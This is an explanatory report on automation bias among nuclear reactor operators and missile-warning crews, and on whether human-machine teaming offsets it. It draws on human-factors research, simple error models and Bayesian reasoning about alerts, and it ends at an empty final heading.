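# Automation bias among nuclear operators, and whether human-machine teaming offsets it

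## Who nuclear operators are and what automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy or the other available evidence warrants. For example, a pilot might follow a faulty flight computer even though a working gauge in plain view contradicts it. Nuclear operators are obvious candidates for this bias because they spend their careers watching machines that almost never fail, and their mistakes could kill many people.

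In this report, nuclear operators are the people who run power reactors from a control room and the members of nuclear-weapon states' armed forces who watch for incoming missiles, relay orders or stand ready to launch. For both groups, engineers have proposed human-machine teaming, which means designing a system so that people and machines work as a unit, sharing information, dividing tasks and checking each other. If teaming offsets automation bias, it might also make it safe to hand more of the work to machines.

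### Reactor crews

In most US plants, several licensed operators work together in a main control room under a shift supervisor, with support from field workers elsewhere on the site (Boring, 2023, *Human Factors for Advanced Reactors*). Operators may work the controls. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, senior operators may also direct the other licensed staff.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes a small staffing lapse at the Shearon Harris plant in 1994 that gives an idea of how a control room is arranged. One post faced the primary controls (the reactor and the water that carries heat away from it), another faced the "balance of plant" (the turbine and everything else), and the third was the senior operator's desk. For about four minutes, with the plant at power, both reactor operators were out of the room and trainees sat at all three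 posts, which put staffing below the legal minimum. The trainee at the balance-of-plant controls noticed that nobody was supervising him, and the senior operator paged an operator to come back.

Much of the physical control is automatic. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden research project in Norway, divides the work into nested loops. In the innermost loop, simple controllers hold quantities such as the water level in a tank at a set value. A safety loop around it shuts the reactor down automatically when something goes wrong. The crew forms the outer loop. It watches displays and alarms, works out the plant's state, follows procedures and acts. So in a typical fault, the automatic systems act first. The crew then has to find out what happened, check that the safety systems worked, and step in if they did not.

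The time a crew has to respond depends on the fault and the reactor design. Automatic shutdown takes seconds, but the diagnosis that follows can take far longer, and some newer designs give the crew a lot of time. For one of these, NuScale's small reactor, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a crew without a dedicated engineering adviser on shift. They did so partly because operators would have ample time to call for outside help, according to the commission's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026).

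Real emergencies are rare, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shaped the staffing rules. Before it, US regulations required one licensed person at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. The minimum crew dates from a 1983 rule that followed the accident. In 2026 the regulator finalized Part 53, a new framework for advanced reactors that lets applicants propose their own minimum if they support it with analysis.

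The job is also changing. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human-factors psychologists at the regulator, note that operators of older plants learned by handling analog controls and picked up cues from vibration and sound. In advanced reactors, operators will mostly supervise automation through screens, with long quiet stretches and then sudden heavy demand when something abnormal happens. Bye asks whether people who have only monitored for a long time can still intervene, and leaves the question open. Vendors often expect such plants to need fewer operators, but according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), no reliable operating experience yet supports that assumption.

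### Warning, command and launch staff

Most of the public detail on the military side concerns the United States. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engines almost as soon as it launches, and computers on the ground process the signal and raise an alert. *First Warning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes what the crews do next. A tone sounds, about six people check the missile's track, trajectory and likely target, and a second experienced operator confirms the reading. The crew then reports to a command center. The whole process takes minutes.

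A missile from Russia would take roughly thirty minutes to reach the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*. The warning team in Colorado has three minutes to judge whether the alert is real, according to a broadcast by Ideastream Public Media (2017). Knight-Boyle (2025) estimates in *All the King's Weapons* that ground radars, which could confirm what the satellites saw, might pick up the missile about ten minutes after launch, though the time varies with the launch point. The president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide, according to an analysts' estimate repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The president could therefore order a launch before the radars have provided any information, as Knight-Boyle points out.

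The staff who relay orders work mainly in the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. They receive the warning, bring senior officials and the president into a conference, confirm the president's identity, and convert any order into a coded message of about 150 characters. Knight-Boyle estimates that the last step takes about a minute.

Launch crews are at the end of the chain. Two officers share a 24-hour shift in a capsule 60 to 70 feet underground and take turns resting so that at least one is always awake. The Department of Defense's *Underground Missile Dwellers* describes this arrangement for a shift in 2018, and Caldwell's *Inside the Capsule* describes the same 24-hour watch in Montana today. When an order arrives, the officers compare its codes with a sealed card, enter the strike plan and turn their keys. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews'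 votes are enough to launch them. The missiles could launch two minutes after the order, while submarine missiles need about fifteen.

Launch officers are responsible for checking that an order is authentic, not for judging whether the warning behind it was true, and they train until their response is close to automatic. Automation bias about an incoming attack is therefore mostly a danger earlier in the chain, among the warning crews and the commanders and advisers who receive their reports.

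No US missile crew has ever received an order to launch at an adversary, but warning crews now see plenty of real launches. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) reports that Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, along with cruise missiles and drones, at Israel on one night in April 2024, and that one US satellite-warning team helped track nearly 200 missiles that October. So a crew's daily experience is that when the tone sounds, a missile is in the air. But the several warnings of a nuclear attack on the United States during the Cold War were all false.

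### Automation bias and related terms

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe two common forms of automation bias in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission when they follow a wrong machine recommendation despite contradicting evidence.

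A reactor example of omission might go like this. Control rooms suffer from floods of alarms, and a plant installs software to filter them. One night the filter hides the alarm for a slowly draining tank. The gauge on the panel shows the level falling, but nobody looks at it, because the alarm list is clean. For commission, imagine a warning officer whose computer reports five missiles in flight. The radar that ought to see them by now shows nothing, and the officer reports an attack anyway. (Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who faced a report of five missiles in 1983, judged it a malfunction.)

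In both examples, contrary evidence was available. If the gauge had failed along with the filter, the crew would still have missed the leak, but because of faulty instruments rather than poor judgment. Counting only how often people follow wrong advice does not distinguish these cases, so experimenters also need a comparison, such as a group that sees the same instruments without automated advice.

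Complacency means checking a machine less because it has usually been right. An operator who has stopped glancing at the gauges is complacent even while the alarms keep working, so complacency can go on for years without causing an error. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's advice when it is correct or more reliable than their own judgment. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm do better, and lost confidence faster in an algorithm that made a mistake than in a person who did. In a control room, an operator with this aversion could override a safety system that was working correctly.

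Calibrated reliance lies between the two and means trusting a machine as far as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. Judging that accuracy is harder than it sounds, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and the satellites never miss a real attack but raise a false alarm on one day in ten thousand. Over a million days, there would be one true alarm and about a hundred false ones. Without other evidence, an alarm would have only about a 1 percent chance of being real, even though the system was right on 9,999 days out of 10,000.

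Suppose a radar gives false alarms just as rarely and for unrelated reasons. Both would be wrong together on one day in a hundred million, so if both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to about 99 percent. The US warning system uses this principle, called "dual phenomenology." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that the system draws on two independent sources that work by different physical means. However, time is short, and the second source may report late. Nobody knows the true figures either, and an attack is more likely in a crisis, so the same alarm deserves more weight then than on a quiet day. But a warning officer who learned to trust the tone from hundreds of conventional launches could easily trust it as much for a nuclear alert, where that trust is least justified.

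### How much the machine does

A decision aid offers a diagnosis or recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous system performs a task for some time without human input. The degree of automation is how much of the sensing, analysis, choice and action the machine performs, and it can be high for one stage and low for another. Missile-warning systems do nearly all the sensing and much of the analysis but leave choice and action to people. A reactor's automatic shutdown system performs all four stages, but only for one narrow task. Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies* covers reactor concepts ranging from highly automated to fully autonomous.

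A person is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until that person approves, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself but the person can stop it. US missile officers are in the loop, because no nuclear missile leaves its silo until they turn their keys. A reactor operator is on the loop when an automatic controller holds a tank's water level, because the operator can take over by hand.

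Neither being in the loop nor being on the loop protects a person against automation bias. Horowitz and colleagues warn that people who are formally in control may still cede their judgment to the machine. This happens in an error of commission, when a person approves what the machine proposes without effectively checking it. A person on the loop is more at risk of errors of omission, because the machine carries on if they do nothing.

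### What would have to be true

The argument that human-machine teaming makes it safe to give nuclear machines more autonomy depends on four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Nuclear operators show the bias. Their training, licensing and procedures may protect them better than a student volunteer, or years of quiet shifts may leave them worse off.
2. Teaming makes them catch more machine errors without rejecting more correct advice. A display that merely urged distrust would reduce errors of commission and fill the control room with needless interventions, so an experimenter has to report both rates.
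3. Teaming does this with rare events, real crews and minutes to act. Volunteers who meet a machine error every tenth trial soon learn to look for one. A reactor crew may wait years, and a second crew member may catch a mistake or may assume that the first has already checked.
4. The people who granted more autonomy relied on that result. A regulator might accept a smaller crew because the reactor can cool itself with no help from anyone. A government might automate its forces because it fears losing them in a first strike, a motive that Horowitz and colleagues expect to weigh most with states whose arsenals are least secure. Teaming could work well in both cases and have had no part in the decision.

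Most measurements of automation bias come from pilots, clinicians, students and cadets. Few come from reactor operators, and fewer still from people who watch for missiles. Specialists draw on evidence from other fields. Morrow and Hughes Green look to aviation, shipping, offshore energy and spaceflight for lessons about reactors, and Horowitz and colleagues rely on flight simulations and accidents with conventional air defenses. Airline pilots are a fair comparison for reactor crews, since they also supervise a reliable machine with a colleague beside them and train for emergencies they will probably never meet. They are a weaker comparison for missile-warning crews. A full test of those crews would require staging a nuclear attack that they believed was real, which no military is likely to allow.

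## Why people stop checking reliable machines, and what that costs

Checking a reliable machine takes effort and almost never turns up an error. A warning officer who verifies every missile alert for a year and finds that every one was right will probably check a little less the next year. That may be sensible, and it becomes automation bias only when checking falls further than the machine's accuracy and the stakes justify.

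### How much checking is worthwhile

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how long a sensible person would spend checking a draft written by an AI. The longer the reviewer looks, the more likely they are to find an error, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. If finding an error takes k minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/k). The reviewer should stop when the errors another minute would prevent no longer justify the time.

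In Lijo's illustrative example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to clean up if missed. Checking then saves time overall when more than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. Above that threshold, the share of work that goes out wrong stays at 0.85 percent even as the AI improves, because the reviewer spends less time checking. If 10 percent of drafts are wrong, the best plan is to spend about 12 minutes on each, which catches 92 percent of the errors. If 2 percent are wrong, the best plan is about 4 minutes, which catches 58 percent.

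A fall in the share of errors that people catch does not prove automation bias, though there is some disagreement about this. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* analyzes a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and concludes that the best pattern of glances does not depend on how reliable the automation is. By that standard, any drop in checking would be a mistake.

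An error in a nuclear setting could do far more harm than the loss of ten hours, which pushes Lijo's threshold toward zero. If the harm equaled 10,000 lost hours, the best check of a machine that errs 2 percent of the time would last about 39 minutes. The US missile-warning team has three minutes. If finding an error still took five minutes on average, a team that checked carefully for all three minutes would find it only 45 percent of the time. Even a crew with no automation bias would do no better, because the limit is time.

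The person who checks may also be little affected by an error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who choose whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result, while their employer cares only about the outcome. The workers are fully rational, yet some verify too little from the employer's point of view, and a better AI can make their output worse. Two workers with almost the same skill at spotting errors may even end up with one verifying everything and the other nothing.

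Misplaced trust makes this worse. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does finishes sooner but lets through ten times as many errors, provided they still check at all. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor wastes time, but the total loss is about a fifth as large. Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers, not people. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none.

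### Why attention drifts

Much of the drop in checking happens without anyone deciding to check less. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on the people who review nuclear safety documents, Stein (2026) describes "learned carelessness," in which high reliability teaches users that checking is usually unnecessary. Stein argues that an aid that is right 95 percent of the time may do the most damage after its users have learned this lesson. The lesson is hard to unlearn because it is true nearly every time.

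People who stop checking a reliable machine turn their attention to whatever else is happening. Kahn and colleagues recount that Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tried the company's Autopilot in 2016 and admitted in an email that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in messages and calls. He knew this was not a recommended use.

An experiment for NASA shows that people can overlook a machine's errors without trusting the machine much. Skitka, in *Automation*, had 80 students do a simplified flying task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that prompted them about events on the gauges and map. The aid gave no prompt for 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The students with the aid had heard that it was imperfect and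 that the gauges were always accurate. They even underrated it, guessing that it flagged about 81 percent of events rather than 94 percent. If excessive belief in the aid were the whole explanation, they should have checked more than its record warranted. More likely, the tracking task took up their attention and they relied on the prompts to know when to look away from it.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately, and explained both mainly in terms of attention. Complacency occurred when people had several tasks at once, so that manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and training or instructions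 did not reliably prevent it.

They explain the overlap roughly as follows. How ready a person is to leave the machine alone depends on their attitudes and on how reliable the machine has been. That readiness shifts their attention toward other work, so they check the raw data less often, or look at it without taking it in. Usually nothing bad happens, so the neglect grows. A visible failure can reverse the process, but in a nuclear control room or a warning center, one may not occur for years.

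Researchers can distinguish automation bias from complacency in an experiment. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues gave people a long run of correct automated help and then a first failure. They used wrong advice to trigger automation bias and missing advice to reveal complacency.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already argued that the trouble lies in the job itself. She observed that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. In a highly automated plant, those tasks are monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge thought people were badly placed to do either.

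People monitor reliable machines poorly because almost nothing happens. Bainbridge, citing a 1950 report on vigilance experiments, argued that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails, and operators are no better at monitoring that. Requiring operators to write down readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

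Automatic control can also hide a fault. Suppose a reactor's tank leaks and a controller opens the supply valve a little further to hold the water level. The level gauge stays steady, so an operator who checks it faithfully will see nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the level drops. Bainbridge therefore wanted machines to monitor unusual movements in the controls as well, and to make their own failures obvious.

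Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. An operator who has only monitored for years may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. For faults that develop within seconds, such as some in pressurized water reactors, Bainbridge advised automating the response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the plant.

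Simulators help operators maintain some skills, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Plants train operators to follow procedures, yet rely on them to improvise in situations the procedures don't cover. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training operators. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that the ironies persisted.

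Bainbridge and Parasuraman and Manzey imply different answers about when a crew is in the most danger. On Bainbridge's account it is during the quiet night shift, when there is nothing to do but watch, while on Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional account it is when the crew is busy with something else. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that contradicts the attentional account, in which operators with light loads left most decisions to the computer and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Taking tasks away from a busy operator should free attention for checking, but it also removes the practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed. A reactor crew could meet both problems in one night, with hours of near silence and then a fault that sets off dozens of alarms.

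The attention account mostly explains whether an operator notices the machine's error. Bainbridge adds that an operator may notice the error and still not know what to do.

### Shared responsibility

Reactor crews and warning crews work in teams, so a second person can catch machine errors that the first misses. If one person catches 80 percent of the errors and a colleague independently catches 80 percent of the rest, only 4 percent get past both. But if the colleague doesn't check because they assume the first person already has, 20 percent get through.

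Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at spotting irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. The same research found that people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of omission and commission, while following procedures did not reduce errors in the same way. This is a concern for nuclear work, which relies heavily on procedures. But Stein writes about regulators' reviews that take months, and a crew that runs the same plant together every day may hold its members accountable more directly.

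### What gets through

A simple model shows how uncorrected errors increase when people check less. Let e be the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, and c the share of those errors that a person catches and corrects. The share of cases that end in an uncorrected error is then e(1 − c). Lijo uses the same formula with different letters. The figures below are illustrative.

| Machine error rate (e) | Share caught (c) | Errors that get through, e(1 − c) |
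|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.020 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.035 |

Suppose a plant replaces a machine that errs in 10 percent of cases with one that errs in 2 percent. If operators go on catching 80 percent of errors, the number that get through falls from 20 per thousand cases to 4. If they relax and catch only 30 percent, it falls to 14. The plant is still safer than before, but it has lost more than half of the expected improvement. If the new machine erred in 5 percent of cases, the same relaxation would leave the plant worse off than before, with 35 errors getting through per thousand.

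Skitka's students fit this pattern. Those who worked with the aid caught about 59 percent of the six events the aid failed to flag, compared with about 97 percent for those who worked without it. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others.

The share of errors caught, c, is the share operators notice multiplied by the share of those they respond to correctly. If operators notice 60 percent of errors and respond correctly to half of those, c is 0.30. Better displays alone could raise c to at most 0.50, even if operators noticed every error.

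The model's main weakness is that it treats all errors as equally bad. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that an average improvement can hide rare but severe failures. If a new machine removed a hundred trivial errors and added one that damaged a reactor core, e would fall, but the plant would be more dangerous.

### Why general suspicion is no cure

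Teaching operators to distrust the machine raises c, the share of its errors that they catch, but it also raises a, the share of its correct advice that they reject. If the machine is wrong in a share e of cases, the total share of cases that end badly is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)a.

Suppose a machine errs in 2 percent of cases, so that on its own it would make 20 errors in 1,000 cases. Relaxed operators who catch 30 percent of its errors and reject 1 percent of its correct advice let about 14 errors through and add about 10 by rejecting correct advice, for a total of 24. If training makes them suspicious, so that they catch 80 percent of errors but reject 10 percent of correct advice, they let only 4 errors through but add 98, for a total of 102. Correct advice is 49 times as common as wrong advice here, so a small rise in the share of correct advice rejected outweighs a large rise in the share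 of errors caught.

The suspicious operators would still be the better choice if missing a machine error did more than about nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a piece of advice. That could be true in a reactor if rejecting the advice only meant an unnecessary shutdown, but it would not be true if it meant turning off a working safety system. A missile-warning crew can make a serious error either way, by reporting an attack that is not happening or dismissing one that is.

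Operators need to be able to tell right advice from wrong, and people may be worse at this than they think. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 hard questions with suggestions from an AI. They took the suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 29 percent of the time. In terms of the model, a is about 0.23 and c is at most 0.39. At those rates, letting people overrule a machine would reduce total errors only if the machine was wrong in more than 37 percent of cases. However, the AI had low confidence on these questions, and the participants were not trained operators.

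People also overrule good machines for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that when a system is more accurate than a person, the two together often do worse than the system alone. It suggests this happens because people want to feel useful and underestimate the system even after seeing its record.

### When an alert is probably false

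So far e has been a single number, but the chance that an alert is wrong depends on the situation as well as on the machine. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, shows how. Let p be the chance of an attack before the alert, d the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm when there is none. Then:

chance that an alert is real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

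The earlier example assumed that the warning system detects every attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If it detected only 99 percent of attacks, an alert on a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, would still have only about a 1 percent chance of being real.

If the chance of an attack on any day of a severe crisis were 1 in 1,000, a million such days would include 1,000 attacks, and the system would give 990 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. An alert would then have about a 91 percent chance of being real, although the system, the tone and the display would be the same as on a calmer day.

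An officer who believes the alert on the quiet day because the system is "99 percent accurate" commits base-rate neglect. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012), a paper about possible radio signals from other civilizations, defines this as judging a hypothesis on the evidence without considering how likely it was beforehand. An officer who dismissed every alert would be right 99 times out of 100 on quiet days and wrong 91 times out of 100 in the crisis. To know how far to trust an alert, the officer therefore needs information that the warning system does not supply, such as whether the two countries are close to war.

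The weak point of the calculation is that nobody knows p. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) notes that having to assume such a figure has long been controversial among radar signal analysts. Holding f constant may also be wrong, because military exercises and missile tests could produce more misleading signals in a crisis. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) proposes that intelligence analysts continually update their estimate of the threat as evidence arrives, and applies the method to the days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Analysts still have to choose when to raise the alarm, weighing the risk of a false alert against the time leaders need to respond.

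### What a second sensor adds

With the figures above, an alert is 9,900 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one (0.99 divided by 0.0001), so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900. A second alert, from a sensor with unrelated errors, multiplies them by 9,900 again, which on a quiet day raises the chance of a real attack from about 1 percent to about 99 percent.

The second sensor is also informative when it detects nothing. In the crisis example, that would lower the chance of an attack from 91 percent to about 9 percent, but only if the sensor would have detected a real attack by then. Ground radars may not pick up a missile until about ten minutes after launch, so a blank screen before then is almost no evidence against an attack.

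How much a second alert adds depends on whether the two sensors' false alarms are independent. If both sensors feed the same computer, a fault in it can make both raise a false alarm together. The table shows how the chance that a double alert is real changes with the share of each sensor's false alarms caused by this fault. The figures are again illustrative.

| Alerts | Quiet day (prior chance 1 in a million) | Crisis (prior chance 1 in 1,000) |
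|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 91% |
| Two sensors, no common fault | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms in common | 49% | 99.9% |
| Two sensors, 10% of false alarms in common | 9% | 99% |
| Two sensors, all false alarms in common | 1% | 91% |

On a quiet day, if a common fault causes just 1 percent of false alarms, the chance that a double alert signals a real attack drops from near certainty to about half. Double false alarms then occur about once in a million days, as often as attacks, instead of once in a hundred million. If the sensors share all their false alarms, the second alert adds no information.

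The US tries to avoid this by requiring sensors that work by different physical means. An essay from the Nautilus Institute describes how US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, uses this dual phenomenology to judge the threat from a possible launch. The essay also mentions that the command relies on "stereo" coverage, in which more than one satellite observes a missile's heat. Stereo coverage helps to fix the missile's path but protects less well against false alarms, because an unusual reflection of sunlight might cause false detections by two infrared satellites at once. Even a satellite and a radar could share a fault if their data pass through the same software.

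People do not seem to discount for overlap between sources. Ben Yaakov and colleagues describe earlier research in which people put more trust in predictions from overlapping sources, although such predictions are often less accurate. A warning officer who sees three matching indicators on a screen may feel three times as sure, even if all three come from one satellite. A second operator who confirms a reading on the same display can also catch the first operator's mistake, but is no more likely than the first to know that the data are wrong.

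## What human-machine teaming proposes to change

A second sensor or operator helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Advocates of human-machine teaming want to apply the same idea to a person and a machine by arranging the work so that each can catch the other's mistakes.

### From dividing the work to sharing it

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces human-machine teaming to 1960, when the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider imagined people working with a computer as they would with a colleague whose skills complemented their own. Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart instead treated computers, methods and training as one system that extended a person's abilities and remained under that person's control.

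Designers of automation have long used a simpler rule, assigning each task to whichever does it better, people or machines. The rule does not cover how operators will know what the machine is doing, or how they will take over a task when the machine fails.

The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), published while Mica Endsley was the service's chief scientist, proposed "flexible autonomy" to deal with this. An airman and a machine would pass control of a task, or of a whole aircraft, back and forth as circumstances changed. They would need a shared picture of the situation, including the raw data, what the data mean and what is likely to happen next. Without it, a pilot might decide to abort a landing while the autopilot kept trying to land. Machines should therefore display their goals, interpretations and forecasts as well as their readings, and should receive the same kind of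 information about the airman.

Endsley later chaired the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a study for an Air Force laboratory, so the two documents share much of their thinking. The committee used "human-AI team" to mean one or more people and one or more AI systems that must coordinate to complete a task. It did not expect such a team to outperform a person or machine alone unless people could understand and predict the machine, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and take control in time.

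A decision aid requires less of both the operator and the machine than teaming does. In *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster describe GridOptions, a tool that gives context and recommendations to staff who run an electricity grid. They call this one-way assistance and contrast it with teaming, in which information flows both ways and people and machine refine the answer together. In a reactor control room, a program that names a likely leak is a decision aid. It would be closer to a teammate if an operator could tell it that a pump was out for maintenance, and it then revised its diagnosis and requested a reading that only a field worker could take.

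The National Academies committee also required team members to depend on each other. By that standard, a map is not a teammate of the soldier who relies on it, and people who each report separately to one officer are not a team. But a satellite and a radar are useful as a check on each other because they report separately. If each adjusted its reading to match the other's, a false alarm in one could spread to both.

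The same problem arises between people and machines. The committee rejected counting the operator as an independent check, like a second sensor, because people judge with the machine's answer in mind, so a wrong answer makes a wrong decision more likely. Teaming therefore has two conflicting aims, to help operators know more about what the machine is doing and to help them form judgments that its mistakes have not already shaped.

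### Teammate or tool

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that "team" is the wrong model. People who think of a machine as a teammate may expect more from it than its designers can deliver, and end up misled or disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertool," which make clear that the person is in charge. Tong adds that the teammate model blurs who is responsible. Shneiderman also argues that more automation need not mean less control. A digital camera, for example, measures light and steadies the image automatically, while the photographer keeps control of the picture.

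The National Academies committee replied that being on a team does not make members equal. It thought people should generally have authority over the machine, and it advised against giving machines human-like features. Search teams, for example, include dogs without expecting them to search the way people do. The committee also argued that coordination becomes more necessary as machines do more on their own.

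Shneiderman's worry about overpromising had some basis. In one study the committee describes, people controlled a remotely piloted aircraft alongside a synthetic crew member. It could communicate in simple language, but it did not anticipate what information the others needed, so they had to ask for it. The people gradually picked up its habits, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but people might also be more likely to trust a more fluent system too much.

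For automation bias, the objection matters most if the word "teammate" changes how people behave. A warning officer who thinks of the computer as an experienced colleague might give it the benefit of the doubt. The camera comparison fits nuclear work poorly, because a photographer can see at once that a picture is bad and take another, while a warning crew may not learn that an alert was false until the time to decide has passed. Most of the remedies below would apply whether the computer is treated as a tool or a teammate.

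### Keeping the operator's judgment separate

In the earlier model, a good remedy raises c, the share of the machine's errors that people notice and correct, without raising a, the share of its correct advice that they reject.

One remedy is to have operators record their own diagnosis before they see the machine's. People who see the machine's answer first tend to start from it and look for reasons to agree or disagree. If they have already recorded a different answer, the conflict is hard to overlook. Operators should therefore notice a larger share of the machine's errors, especially wrong advice they would otherwise have followed. They also get regular practice at diagnosis.

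But an operator who notices a conflict with the machine still doesn't know which of them is right. If the machine is wrong in 2 percent of cases and an operator working alone is wrong in 20 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, then in 1,000 cases only the operator will be right about 16 times and only the machine about 196 times. Operators who always stuck to their first answer would make ten times as many errors as the machine. When the two disagree, the crew should therefore check the instruments again.

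Missile-warning crews could not use this remedy in its simple form, because they learn from the machine's alert that there is something to judge. But at the start of each shift they could record their estimate of p, the prior chance of an attack, and weigh any alert against it.

Another remedy is to let the person decide first and have the machine look for problems with the decision. The U.S. Air Force paper favors this kind of critic over a system that recommends an answer. The machine can quickly simulate a proposed plan and point out where it might fail. Because its comments come after the decision, they cannot have influenced it. The critic mainly catches the person's errors. In the model, it should lower *a* by warning operators who are about to reject correct advice.

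To raise c, designers could add a second system that looks for errors in the first one's answers, perhaps by presenting the best case for the next most likely diagnosis. Like a second sensor, it would help only if its errors were independent of the first system's, and two programs that read the same failed gauge may well agree on a wrong diagnosis. Operators would soon learn to dismiss constant objections, and a persuasive case for a wrong alternative could lead them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

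### Showing what the machine is doing

A machine that displays its confidence could help operators decide when to check. Suppose it is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and 16 of those errors are among the 100 cases it marks as low-confidence. A crew that checked only those 100 would find an error in about one in six, compared with one in 50 if it checked cases at random. This could raise c with little effect on a, because the crew would have no new reason to doubt the other 900.

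That works only if the confidence rating is accurate. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Petrov recalled that the Soviet system assigned the "highest" confidence to its false report of a missile strike. A rating can also reflect the sensor data accurately and still mislead if it leaves out how unlikely an attack was beforehand.

A single number also does not show the source of the uncertainty. The National Academies committee distinguishes uncertainty about the data, about what they mean, about what will happen next and about whether a chosen action will work. Operators need another measurement if a sensor is missing, but they may need a second opinion if a pattern is ambiguous. Machines should also show when they are near the limits of what they can handle, but the committee recognized that some systems cannot detect those limits. A machine could be wrong and still display high confidence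 in a situation its designers never considered.

Transparency includes more than confidence ratings, and the committee separates displays of what a machine is doing now from explanations of how it reached a result. It expects operators to rely mostly on the displays in an emergency, because they have no time to absorb a long explanation. Explanations are more useful before or after an emergency, when they can improve an operator's understanding of the system.

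Bye describes another distinction, from the researchers Skraaning and Jamieson. "Seeing-into" transparency explains the automation itself, while "seeing-through" transparency explains what the automation is for and what it is doing for the user. In the earlier example of a controller that hides a leak by letting more water into the tank, seeing into the controller might mean looking at its settings and calculations. Seeing through it would mean looking at the process it controls, where the flow into the tank has doubled but the level has not risen, so water must be escaping. Bye regards the inner workings of AI as a black box but thinks designers might still achieve seeing-through transparency, for example by showing the reasons behind a conclusion.

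Seeing the underlying process should help operators notice an error and respond to it, since they learn what is wrong with the plant as well as with the machine. It could also lower a, by showing that a surprising action is correct. The committee found that transparent displays had generally helped in experiments, though the displays varied widely in what they showed. It also noted that transparency helps only once a person's attention is on the machine, so an operator who is busy elsewhere will not see the flow into the tank, however clear the display is.

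### Practice and accountability

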